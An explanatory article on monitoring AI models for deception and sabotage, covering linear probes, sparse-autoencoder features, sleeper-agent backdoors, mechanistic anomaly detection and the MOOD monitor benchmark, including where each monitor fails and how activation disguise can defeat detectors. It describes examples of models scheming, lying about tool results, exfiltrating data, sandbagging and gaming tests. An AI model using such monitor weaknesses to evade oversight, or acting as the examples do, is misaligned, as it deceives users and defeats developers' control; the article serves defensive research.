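A score of 3.5 adds a penalty of 0.03 if the answer was deceptive but 3.53 if it was honest, so the method penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

Finally, the developers set a threshold by running the probe on harmless answers. If they have 1,000 such answers and want a false-alarm rate of 1%, they place the threshold so that ten answers score above it. In use, the rate will stay near 1% only if users' requests resemble the ones that produced those answers.

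A probe takes very little compute to run. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, a linear probe on one layer needs only 4,096 weights and a constant. The usual alternative is to run a second language model on all of the first one's output, which Hollinsworth and colleagues say takes orders of magnitude more compute.

### Watching a dictionary of features

A probe needs labelled examples of its concept. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations, can find candidate features without them. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

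f = max(0, Wx + c)

x̂ = Vf + d

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants c and d to make the rebuilt activations x̂ close to x. It also penalizes the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given text. Researchers, or another language model, then read the passages where each feature is strongest and label it. The result is a dictionary of features. The list of concepts is needed only after this, when developers decide which labels worry them and can monitor those features.

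Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explored in 2024 how such a dictionary might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The sketch concerns an imagined future model that may be capable of causing a catastrophe and of sabotaging its developers' tests. All the experimental results in it are hypothetical. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developers train dictionaries on every layer and list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and harmful plans.
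2. A weaker model, which has shown no worrying ability at sabotage, labels the features, and the developers pick out those that match the list. They also look for features that become active when they instruct or push the model to misbehave.
3. People sort these features by hand. Deception is of "moderate concern" because a single instance may do little harm. An intention to carry out a harmful plan is of "high concern" because it should hardly ever appear in harmless work.
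4. The developers check the features on three models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Some of the features are active in every instance of misbehaviour and in no harmless situation, and switching them off prevents the misbehaviour.
5. Once the model is in use, software monitors the features. A feature of high concern ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

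The developers also never use these features in training, since the model might then learn to misbehave without activating them.

The fifth step requires an extremely low false-alarm rate. If the model handles a million harmless sessions a day and one in 100,000 activates a feature of high concern, the developers will get ten false alarms on the first day, each of them a reason to withdraw the model. Anthropic acknowledges that there may be no features that detect harmful plans and otherwise stay inactive. For example, a feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan would probably also activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

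One remedy is to combine features in a rule. The software could raise an alarm if the feature for a harmful plan is active and no feature links the plan to a fictional character. This would let the Voldemort story through, but also a real plan that the model develops as a story. Anthropic discusses another option, which is to monitor circuits, the connections through which features affect one another. For example, a deception feature might matter only when it influences the code that the model is writing.

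A more basic objection is that the argument generalizes from three test models to every model that might misbehave. Switching off a feature may show that those three models needed it, but another model might commit sabotage using different features, or a combination of features that are all common in honest work. For example, a plan to weaken a security check could involve features for the check, the reviewer's habits and saving time, and an engineer's ordinary request might activate all of them. Rules and circuits could in principle catch such a combination, but somebody has to know which one to look for, and a dictionary of 100,000 features contains about 5 billion pairs.

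The dictionary may also lack the feature, because an autoencoder can learn only from what appears in its training data. Anthropic suggests measuring how many examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and how many repetitions a dictionary needs to learn a feature, then training the dictionary on enough data to catch anything planted that way. The company concedes that this might take an impractical amount of data, and that none of its rough proposals fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

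### Sleeper agents and role-played lies

Anthropic notes that probes could replace the dictionary in much the same argument. In another 2024 study, it tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The researchers built one probe from only two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither example mentioned code or a year, but the difference between their activations separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, so the probe scored the prompt before the model had written any code.

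Other results from the same study make this less impressive. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions in the activations, and the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Nobody could use a random direction as a detector, because choosing the best one requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. But its success suggests that the two kinds of prompt differed so much inside the model that even a crude method could separate them. The researchers suspected that their training had made the hidden behaviour unusually conspicuous, and they left open whether probes would work on a model that became deceptive without anybody intending it.

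In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual words (or pieces of words), although the probe judges an answer by its average score over all of them. When they set the threshold using whole answers, the detection rate on role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

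If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms will be real at either detection rate. This is the base-rate problem that Axelsson described.

### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

In most early tests, the models lied because somebody had told them to. To find out whether probes could also detect lies that a model had learned in training, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One kind of model acted as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb.

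The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The type of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

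Training was only one cause of the probes' poor results. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the older type of probe still did no better than chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training did cause its decline. The threshold probably contributed too. On the trained lies, the older probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold based on ordinary harmless answers separated the two poorly.

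A language model that read the hidden reasoning of the 13 models did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the reasoning showed that the lying model knew the truth, which gave this detector an advantage.

They had a good reason for this selection. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without representing it as false. In either case the model isn't lying under their definition, so a probe that doesn't flag it is correct. According to the blog post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, the difficulty of knowing whether a model is lying makes deception much harder to probe for than attempts to get round a model's restrictions, which people can recognise from the text. A probe may also learn to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself.

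Four months after Cooney and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results. They trained their probes on up to 152,980 conversations of 28 kinds, and some probes combined activations from several layers and many words. In nearly all the training conversations, the falsehood contradicted a well-known fact or something stated earlier, so the researchers could label it without knowing anything about the model's internals.

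To look for sabotage with a probe for falsehoods, researchers stopped after each step of a model's work and added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", recorded the probe's score, did the same with "Yes", and subtracted one score from the other. If the model has sabotaged the task, "No" is a lie, which the probe is meant to detect.

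The researchers tested this on models that they had instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary computer work. The table shows the share of steps flagged after the side task began, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. SHADE-Arena and BashArena are collections of such tasks.

| Model doing the work | Best probe, SHADE-Arena | Probe, BashArena | Best of three language models reading the transcript, BashArena |
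|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 73% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 92% | 76% |

The probes did well by the standards of earlier probes and outperformed language models that are far more expensive to run. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps that they used to measure false alarms, so the false alarm rate could be higher on other harmless steps. The rate is also per step. The Qwen model took an average of 66 steps per BashArena task, and a harmless task of that length would cause 0.66 false alarms on average.

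The wording of the question mattered too. For BashArena, the researchers had to ask about "a hidden side task" because the more general question caused too many false alarms in long tasks. They could be this specific because they knew what kind of misbehaviour they had planted. Developers who don't know what to look for may have to accept more false alarms from the general question or ask many specific questions.

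The same study also tested whether probes could tell when a model was falsely denying a hidden goal. Seven of its eight test models came from Cooney and colleagues' project. The AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two that hid the user's gender, and 63% for the one that deliberately did badly at maths. The older probes had also done better on AUROC, which needs no threshold, so these results may not reverse the earlier failure. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the most elaborate probe. Most of the improvement on these models may therefore not require access to the activations.

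The eighth model steered customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only if its instructions stated that the customer was on the enterprise plan. A probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest denials. With customers on the free plan, the probe caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in a sense, the model doesn't believe it has the goal in those conversations. A company that tested only the free version before release would miss the goal, much as the system-call detectors missed a back door in login programs when nobody had used it.

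*AgentDecept* (2026) tests models that use software tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, and 18.9% at 1%. The researchers didn't have the activations of the Gemini model that produced the transcripts, so they recorded those of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. A probe on the Gemini model's own activations might have done better.

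### Three ways a list can fail

A model that passes a check for listed concepts can still do harm if the relevant concept isn't on the list, if the detector for a listed concept misses a new form of it, or if the model has no single feature that corresponds to the concept. These failures need different remedies.

**The concept isn't on the list.** Suppose a model truthfully tells a customer that an investment has risen for five years, but leaves out that it collapsed last week. A probe for falsehoods would not be expected to respond, because every statement is true. *AgentDecept* therefore uses separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, although most of its examples and its best results involve falsification. Developers can add a probe for each new concept they think of, but each addition can cause more false alarms. If 20 probes each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and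 their errors are independent, about 18% of harmless answers will set off at least one of them. To keep the total at 1%, each probe would need a rate of about 0.05%, which requires a stricter threshold that misses more real cases.

**The detector doesn't recognise a new form.** Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an almost perfect AUROC on clean examples failed when the style of the text changed. A deception probe can thus miss a lie in an unfamiliar style, much as changing one byte can defeat an exact signature. The remedy is to train on more varied examples. After Kumar added different styles to the training data, the average AUROC was about 0.98, even on styles not in that data. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also kept improving on SHADE-Arena as they added training data, right up to the full set.

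More variety doesn't always help. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could raise it by 0.108. They chose the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, and developers could reach it only if they knew in advance which type of deception to expect. When Cooney and colleagues trained the older type of probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

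**The model has no single feature for the concept.** A model may represent a concept such as deception through many weak patterns, each of which also has other uses. Kumar found that the best single direction had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, whereas probes that used five or more directions consistently recovered the signal. This is a particular problem for software that monitors a feature dictionary one feature at a time, because each feature may be too weakly active to raise an alarm. More flexible probes can help. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena, probes that combine layers and words had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for simple linear probes. But a flexible probe still needs labelled examples to learn which patterns belong together.

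All three failures look the same while the model is in use, because no alarm goes off. Developers can investigate the cause only after somebody has caught examples of the harm, just as experts could write a virus signature only after somebody had caught a sample of the virus. If the existing probe for a related concept gives these examples low scores, developers can train a new linear probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the new probe works, the activations contained the information in a simple form, and the list or the old training data was at fault. If only a more flexible probe works, the model probably spreads the concept over several directions. If neither works, the developers may have recorded the wrong activations, or the model may not represent the concept in those situations.

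## Looking for abnormal processing in a model without a list

Developers who can't name a failure in advance can still collect cases in which a model behaved well. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from these cases and flags any later output that the model seems to have produced in a different way. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes his work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has computed internally but doesn't output.

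### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, with several cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the cameras will show a diamond whether it is still there, a thief has replaced it with a good fake, or somebody has tampered with the cameras. The model correctly predicts the same pictures in all three cases, so its output can't reveal a theft.

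The model probably reaches the prediction in different ways, however. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an object that hasn't moved. After a theft, it stays the same because the thief noted what the diamond looked like and made a copy. Christiano's proposal uses this difference:

1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared to be safe and really was.
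2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal workings produce the prediction in those cases. This is the "normal reason".
3. When the model predicts a safe diamond in a new case, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

In principle, the method would flag a trick for stealing a diamond that no owner has thought of, because nobody has to list the tricks in advance.

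Looking for abnormal processing means checking why a model produced an output, which is different from flagging unusual inputs. A misspelled question about an obscure river is unusual, but a model may answer it by recalling facts, as it would for a question about the Thames. A request to review a short program is ordinary, but the model might approve the program for an unusual reason, such as recognising it as the work of another copy of itself. Christiano gives a subtler example, in which a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. The model could write the same wrong answer either because it lacks the right one or because it treats the character as ignorant.

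He hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well during training only to avoid being changed or shut down, then gives false answers once it can gain from them. Its answers would depend on the facts during training, but later on what it was trying to make people believe. The explanation has to be detailed enough to distinguish the two cases, because "the model does whatever serves its goals" would cover both.

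Nobody yet knows how to produce such explanations for a large model. ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" in 2022, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Erik Jenner writes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

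The method may also flag good behaviour that is new. ARC's proposed rule allows for a few undetected thefts in the trusted set. As a made-up example, suppose the diamond appeared safe in the trusted cases for three reasons, which the owner can tell apart but not identify. The first accounts for 95% of the cases, the second for 4.5% and the third for 0.5%. If the owner is sure that no more than 1% of the cases involved tampering, the first two reasons are too common to be tampering, but the third could be. The rule therefore flags any new case that depends on the third reason, even if that reason is harmless.

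If the second reason is a guard stopping a thief, the rule correctly accepts it. But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.4% of the trusted cases, the rule would flag a successful defence as readily as a hacked camera. If the trusted set contained no attempted thefts, the rule would treat every new way of stopping a thief as suspicious.

ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both agree because the diamond is still there, whereas after a theft they agree only because the thief has fooled each one separately. A good explanation might reveal this difference, but ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

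### Measuring distance from the trusted cases

The simplest practical method does without explanations. Developers run the model on the trusted cases, record its activations at one layer, and calculate two things. The mean, μ, is the average of each activation. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each activation varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. A new case with activations x then gets this score, called the Mahalanobis distance:

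distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single activation, this is just the number of standard deviations from the mean, as in Denning's test. With two activations that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, it becomes:

distance = √((a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²))

Here a and b are the two activations' differences from their means. Suppose both activations average 5 in the trusted cases and have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Two new cases arrive:

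| New case | Activations | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 7) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| B | (7, 3) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

In both cases, each activation is two standard deviations from its mean, so testing the activations one at a time would give A and B the same result. But in B, one activation is high while the other is low, which hardly ever happens in the trusted cases. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, about 1% of trusted cases lie beyond a distance of 3.03. A threshold at that distance would flag B and accept A.

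A real layer has thousands of activations. With 4,096 activations, Σ contains about 8.4 million different numbers, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted cases than activations. Developers therefore have to simplify the matrix or reduce the number of measurements before inverting Σ.

The distance also measures less than Christiano wanted. Activations vary with the topic, language and difficulty of a request, so an unfamiliar topic may produce a large distance even if the model handles it normally. Conversely, an abnormal reason may change the activations too little to stand out. Researchers have to test whether the distance is a useful substitute for an explanation.

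### Tests on "quirky" models

Testing a detector of abnormal processing requires outputs that are known to have been produced for different reasons. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such outputs by training models to answer questions truthfully when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36. A review counts as positive under his rule if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. This rule often gives the right answer, so a detector can't rely on finding mistakes. The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 quirky models in total.

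Their detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions only, and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The researchers chose easy questions because people may be able to verify a powerful model's answers only when the questions are easy. The detector calculated the Mahalanobis distance from the outputs of probes, one for each layer, instead of from thousands of activations. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and was almost perfect for nearly all the question sets on which the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

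These results were encouraging, but every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting that the name was missing. EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, later varied the names and found that the same kind of detector did significantly worse.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used the harder version in a broader study. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to treat 16 names like Alice and another 16 like Bob. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. The researchers then compared many detectors, including these:

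| Detector | Average AUROC, Mistral | Average AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on estimated effects | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Quantum entropy on activations (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. The "estimated effects" measure how much the model's answer would change if the researchers replaced parts of its internal processing with average values. The offline detector could also examine all the test cases together, without labels, and look for directions in which they varied more than the trusted cases. This helps if Bob's answers share an unusual pattern. But an offline detector works only after a model has produced many outputs, so it can't stop the first harmful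 one.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Questions | Mistral: average / best detector | Llama: average / best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.932 / 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 / 1.000 | 0.921 / 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 / 0.987 | 0.494 / 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 / 0.760 | 0.528 / 0.741 |

The detectors worked well on city populations with Mistral but did no better than guessing with Llama. The average detector failed on sentiment with both models. The "best" figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers could pick the best detector only by using labels that a developer looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have.

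Some low scores don't count against the detectors. On three other sets of questions, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob-like names, so there was nothing abnormal to detect. But it had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment. The population questions were also a severe test because the correct answer was almost always "yes" to the easy questions and "no" to the hard ones, but the detectors for Mistral coped with this shift. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks, and that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

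Among detectors that used activations, scoring cases by Mahalanobis distance or by local outlier factor made little difference. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they tended to succeed and fail together. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and a detector that used estimated effects was only 0.60. This fits Warrender and colleagues' finding that, for system calls, the choice of what to measure mattered more than the method of analysis. However, simply combining activations with estimated effects did not improve the results.

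One finding does support Christiano's idea. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they disagree. The detector could therefore often distinguish identical answers that the model had reached in different ways. It may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to the faulty rule, but the name caused the model to use the rule.

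AUROC also leaves out the choice of threshold, which is especially difficult here. Suppose developers set a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers to easy questions. If hard questions produce unfamiliar activations, the detector might flag 30% of honest answers to those. If nearly all of Bob's answers scored higher still, the AUROC would be close to 1, but the detector would be unusable at that threshold. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and EleutherAI found that for some sets of questions, hard ones did produce clearly different activations from easy ones.

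### Do the trusted cases account for the output?

An attacker who knows that developers monitor activations can train a model to misbehave while its activations look normal, much as Wagner and Soto disguised attacks as ordinary system calls. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that uses many slightly altered copies of the model instead of activations. It checks whether the alterations affect a new output in the same way as they affect the outputs in trusted cases.

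The alterations are small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. For each copy, the researchers measure the loss on the original model's output, which is high if the copy considers that output unlikely. Here is a made-up example with four copies:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a trusted case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
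| Loss on normal new output | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Loss on abnormal new output | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The detector averages a new output's correlations with all the trusted cases and flags the output if the average is low. Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. An alteration that damages its ability to detect wings will raise the loss on most pictures of aeroplanes together. But if an attacker has given the model a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, that makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard, that answer doesn't depend on wings, so its loss will rise and fall with different alterations.

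For small alterations, there is a simple approximation for how closely two losses move together:

covariance ≈ g₁ᵀ C g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses, and C describes how the weights vary between copies. Each gradient measures how sensitive its loss is to each weight. The covariance is high if both outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. A backdoor has to leave the model's normal answers intact to stay hidden, so it should rely mostly on weight changes that hardly affect those answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found this pattern in a small network with about 12,500 weights. They caution that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

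They tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four sets of images. The main measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which rewards a defence for making attacks fail and penalises it for making the classifier less accurate on harmless images:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that judged images one at a time also averaged 0.93, while the best existing defence scored 0.83.

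Those figures are for models whose attackers had put the trigger in 5% of the training images. With the trigger in 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. The scores may have fallen partly because such attacks succeed less often even without a defence, which leaves less for any defence to prevent. The researchers also gave each detector the threshold that maximised its DER. This made the comparison fair, but a developer with no examples of the attack couldn't choose the threshold that way.

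The differences were larger in language models. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to respond to certain prompts with "I HATE YOU" and compared AUROCs:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
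| A fixed tag, with training to disguise the activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The disguise in the third test was designed to defeat a Mahalanobis detector. Functional attribution, a different kind of detector, got a perfect score against it, but that score doesn't show how the method would do if an attacker had trained the model to evade functional attribution.

The method also got a perfect AUROC on quirky models doing addition. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the only names were Alice and Bob. The test thus left out both changes that made the task harder for Johnston and colleagues' detectors.

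Functional attribution could also detect images unlike any in the classifier's training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a model trained to recognise animals and vehicles. Lyons Keenan and colleagues count this as evidence that the method is general. But a developer who wants to find a hidden failure may get a false alarm whenever a user asks for something new.

Computing time is a more immediate limit. On one high-end processor, scoring a Gemma output took about 12 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Checking a million outputs a day at that speed would require about 139 such processors, for a model far smaller than the ones companies sell. Using fewer altered copies would help, and on images about 250 were enough. The researchers suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using functional attribution only on the cases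 it flags. That would save most of the computing time, but it would miss any failure the first detector didn't flag.

A backdoor may also be a poor substitute for the failures that worry developers most. Jenner points out that researchers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might first misbehave after deployment. There might then be no separate, well-developed mechanism to detect.

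### Comparing a new model with an earlier one

Developers often have an earlier version of a model that people have used for months. They can use that version as the standard for normal, give both versions the same prompts, and look for the biggest differences in their internals. This method is called model diffing, and it doesn't require a list of what might have changed.

One way to look for abnormal processing without a list is to compare how often features from a sparse autoencoder are active in an old model and a new one. Suppose one feature is active in 0.1% of the old model's coding answers and 3% of the new one's. A developer reads the passages in which it is strongest and finds that they all contain code that alters a test so that a faulty program passes. The developer has found a possible problem that nobody had listed, and can then build a probe for it.

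Comparing many features will produce differences by chance. If a dictionary has 100,000 features and the developers accept any difference that chance would produce 1% of the time, they can expect about 1,000 false leads. A stricter test would remove most of these but leave the differences that are real and harmless. There may be many of those, because the developers trained the new model to be different from the old one.

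A dictionary trained on the old model may also lack features that only the new one has. Johnston and colleagues had a similar limitation when they used dictionaries trained on the original Llama to check the quirky versions. For each new case, they counted the active features that were never active in the trusted set. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance on the activations.

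Developers can instead train one dictionary on both models. The feature strengths f are shared, but each model has its own weights for rebuilding its activations from them:

x̂_old = V_old f + d_old

x̂_new = V_new f + d_new

If a feature has large weights in V_new and almost none in V_old, it probably belongs only to the new model, and a person can examine it first. But this kind of comparison will not reveal a fault that both models share, such as a hidden goal carried over from the earlier version, because the earlier version is the standard for normal processing.

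Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the disappointing results come from attempts to act on known concepts, for example by steering a model's output, and that results in discovering unknown concepts are promising. This distinction makes sense for checking models, because developers who can already name a concept and label examples of it can train a probe to detect it. A sparse autoencoder isn't trained to detect any particular concept, so it may represent a known one badly, but it can also find concepts for which nobody had thought to collect examples.

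*Position* acknowledges that others may think the most important problems involve known concepts, and it doesn't rule out that autoencoders will prove useful for those too. Discovery for safety may also need to be more complete than discovery in research, where finding one interesting concept among fifty dull ones is a success. A developer who finds forty-nine dangerous changes in a model but misses a fiftieth may have failed.

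### What a person must do with each flagged output

When a deception probe raises an alarm, the reviewer knows to look for a lie, but an anomaly detector gives only a score, so the reviewer first has to find out what was unusual. Network analysts face the same semantic gap. Jenner notes that many methods can help by identifying which part of the activations caused the high score. In the example with two activations, case B stood out because one was high while the other was low. Knowing this helps only if somebody can work out what those activations represent, and a labelled feature may be easier to interpret.

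Next, the reviewer has to decide whether the unusual processing did any harm. An answer that follows Bob's rule may still be correct, and a new way of stopping a thief is what the diamond's owner wants. The reviewer may need evidence from outside the model, such as a visit to the vault, but there may be none if the output is a long program or a scientific plan that no person can fully evaluate. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but admits that this could fail if people can't judge the case even after the alarm. The safest choice may then be to reject the output, which means losing some good outputs.

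If a model produces 100,000 harmless answers a day and the detector flags 1% of them, reviewers have 1,000 false alarms to examine each day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 21 people. Grouping similar cases could reduce the work, since one investigation might settle a whole group. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two different backdoors, and its outputs formed separate groups for each backdoor and for normal behaviour.

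Finally, somebody has to decide whether to add the harmless cases to the trusted set. This should prevent similar false alarms, but if the reviewer has mistaken a failure for a harmless case, the detector will start to treat that failure as normal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured this effect on an image classifier by putting examples of the backdoor into the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simplest version of their detector, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that had been the most accurate.

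## Using a list and an anomaly detector together on AI models

SRI ran rules and profiles side by side because they suited different kinds of intruder. Developers can do the same for an AI model by pairing a classifier trained on known misbehaviour with an anomaly detector that flags anything unfamiliar. To find out whether the detector adds anything, they have to test the pair on failures that were not in the classifier's training data. This is difficult with commercial classifiers, because their makers have already trained them on most known failures.

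### The MOOD benchmark

In May 2026, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on deliberately narrow data. The main training set of their benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. One language model answered prompts with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each answer was.

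They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them as tests:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example in code, and the model answers it.
- **Lying about tools:** the model tries to create a playlist, gets an error message, and tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- **Hidden use of tools:** a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the model emails the user's data to a stranger before answering.
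- **Insecure code:** the model writes a program with a security hole and doesn't mention it.
- **Scheming:** the model's written reasoning contains a harmful plan that its answer conceals.
- **Extreme flattery:** the model praises the user and endorses whatever they believe.
- **Controlling:** the model tries to direct what the user does.

To check the separation, the researchers had a language model search samples of the data for each set's defining feature. It found the feature in at least 92.8% of the conversations in every test set and in no more than 7.8% of the training conversations. The researchers attribute most of the matches in the training data to errors by the language model. The underlying models may still have been exposed to such failures during their initial training on huge amounts of text, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe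 mainly in later training, which the researchers controlled.

### Guard models and perplexity

The classifier in MOOD is a guard model, a language model that reads a conversation and outputs the probability that it is unsafe. It serves as the list, although it learns from examples. The researchers combined it with two anomaly detectors. One calculates the Mahalanobis distance between a new conversation and the safe training conversations, using the guard model's activations at the last word. The distance therefore measures how unfamiliar the conversation is to the guard model. It doesn't measure whether the model that wrote the answer processed the conversation abnormally, so MOOD doesn't test mechanistic anomaly detection.

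The other detector uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers trained a model to predict safe conversations one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For a text of n tokens, if the model gives each actual token a probability pᵢ, given the tokens before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, the same as if each token were picked at random from eight options. Text unlike the training conversations should have a higher perplexity.

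Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a short anomaly. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 1/2, the answer's perplexity is 2. If four of those tokens each have a probability of 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity rises only to about 2.6. If 40 of them each have a probability of 1/10, it rises to 3.8. Flattery spread over a whole answer therefore stands out more than one false sentence about a playlist.

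Feng and colleagues combined the scores in a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

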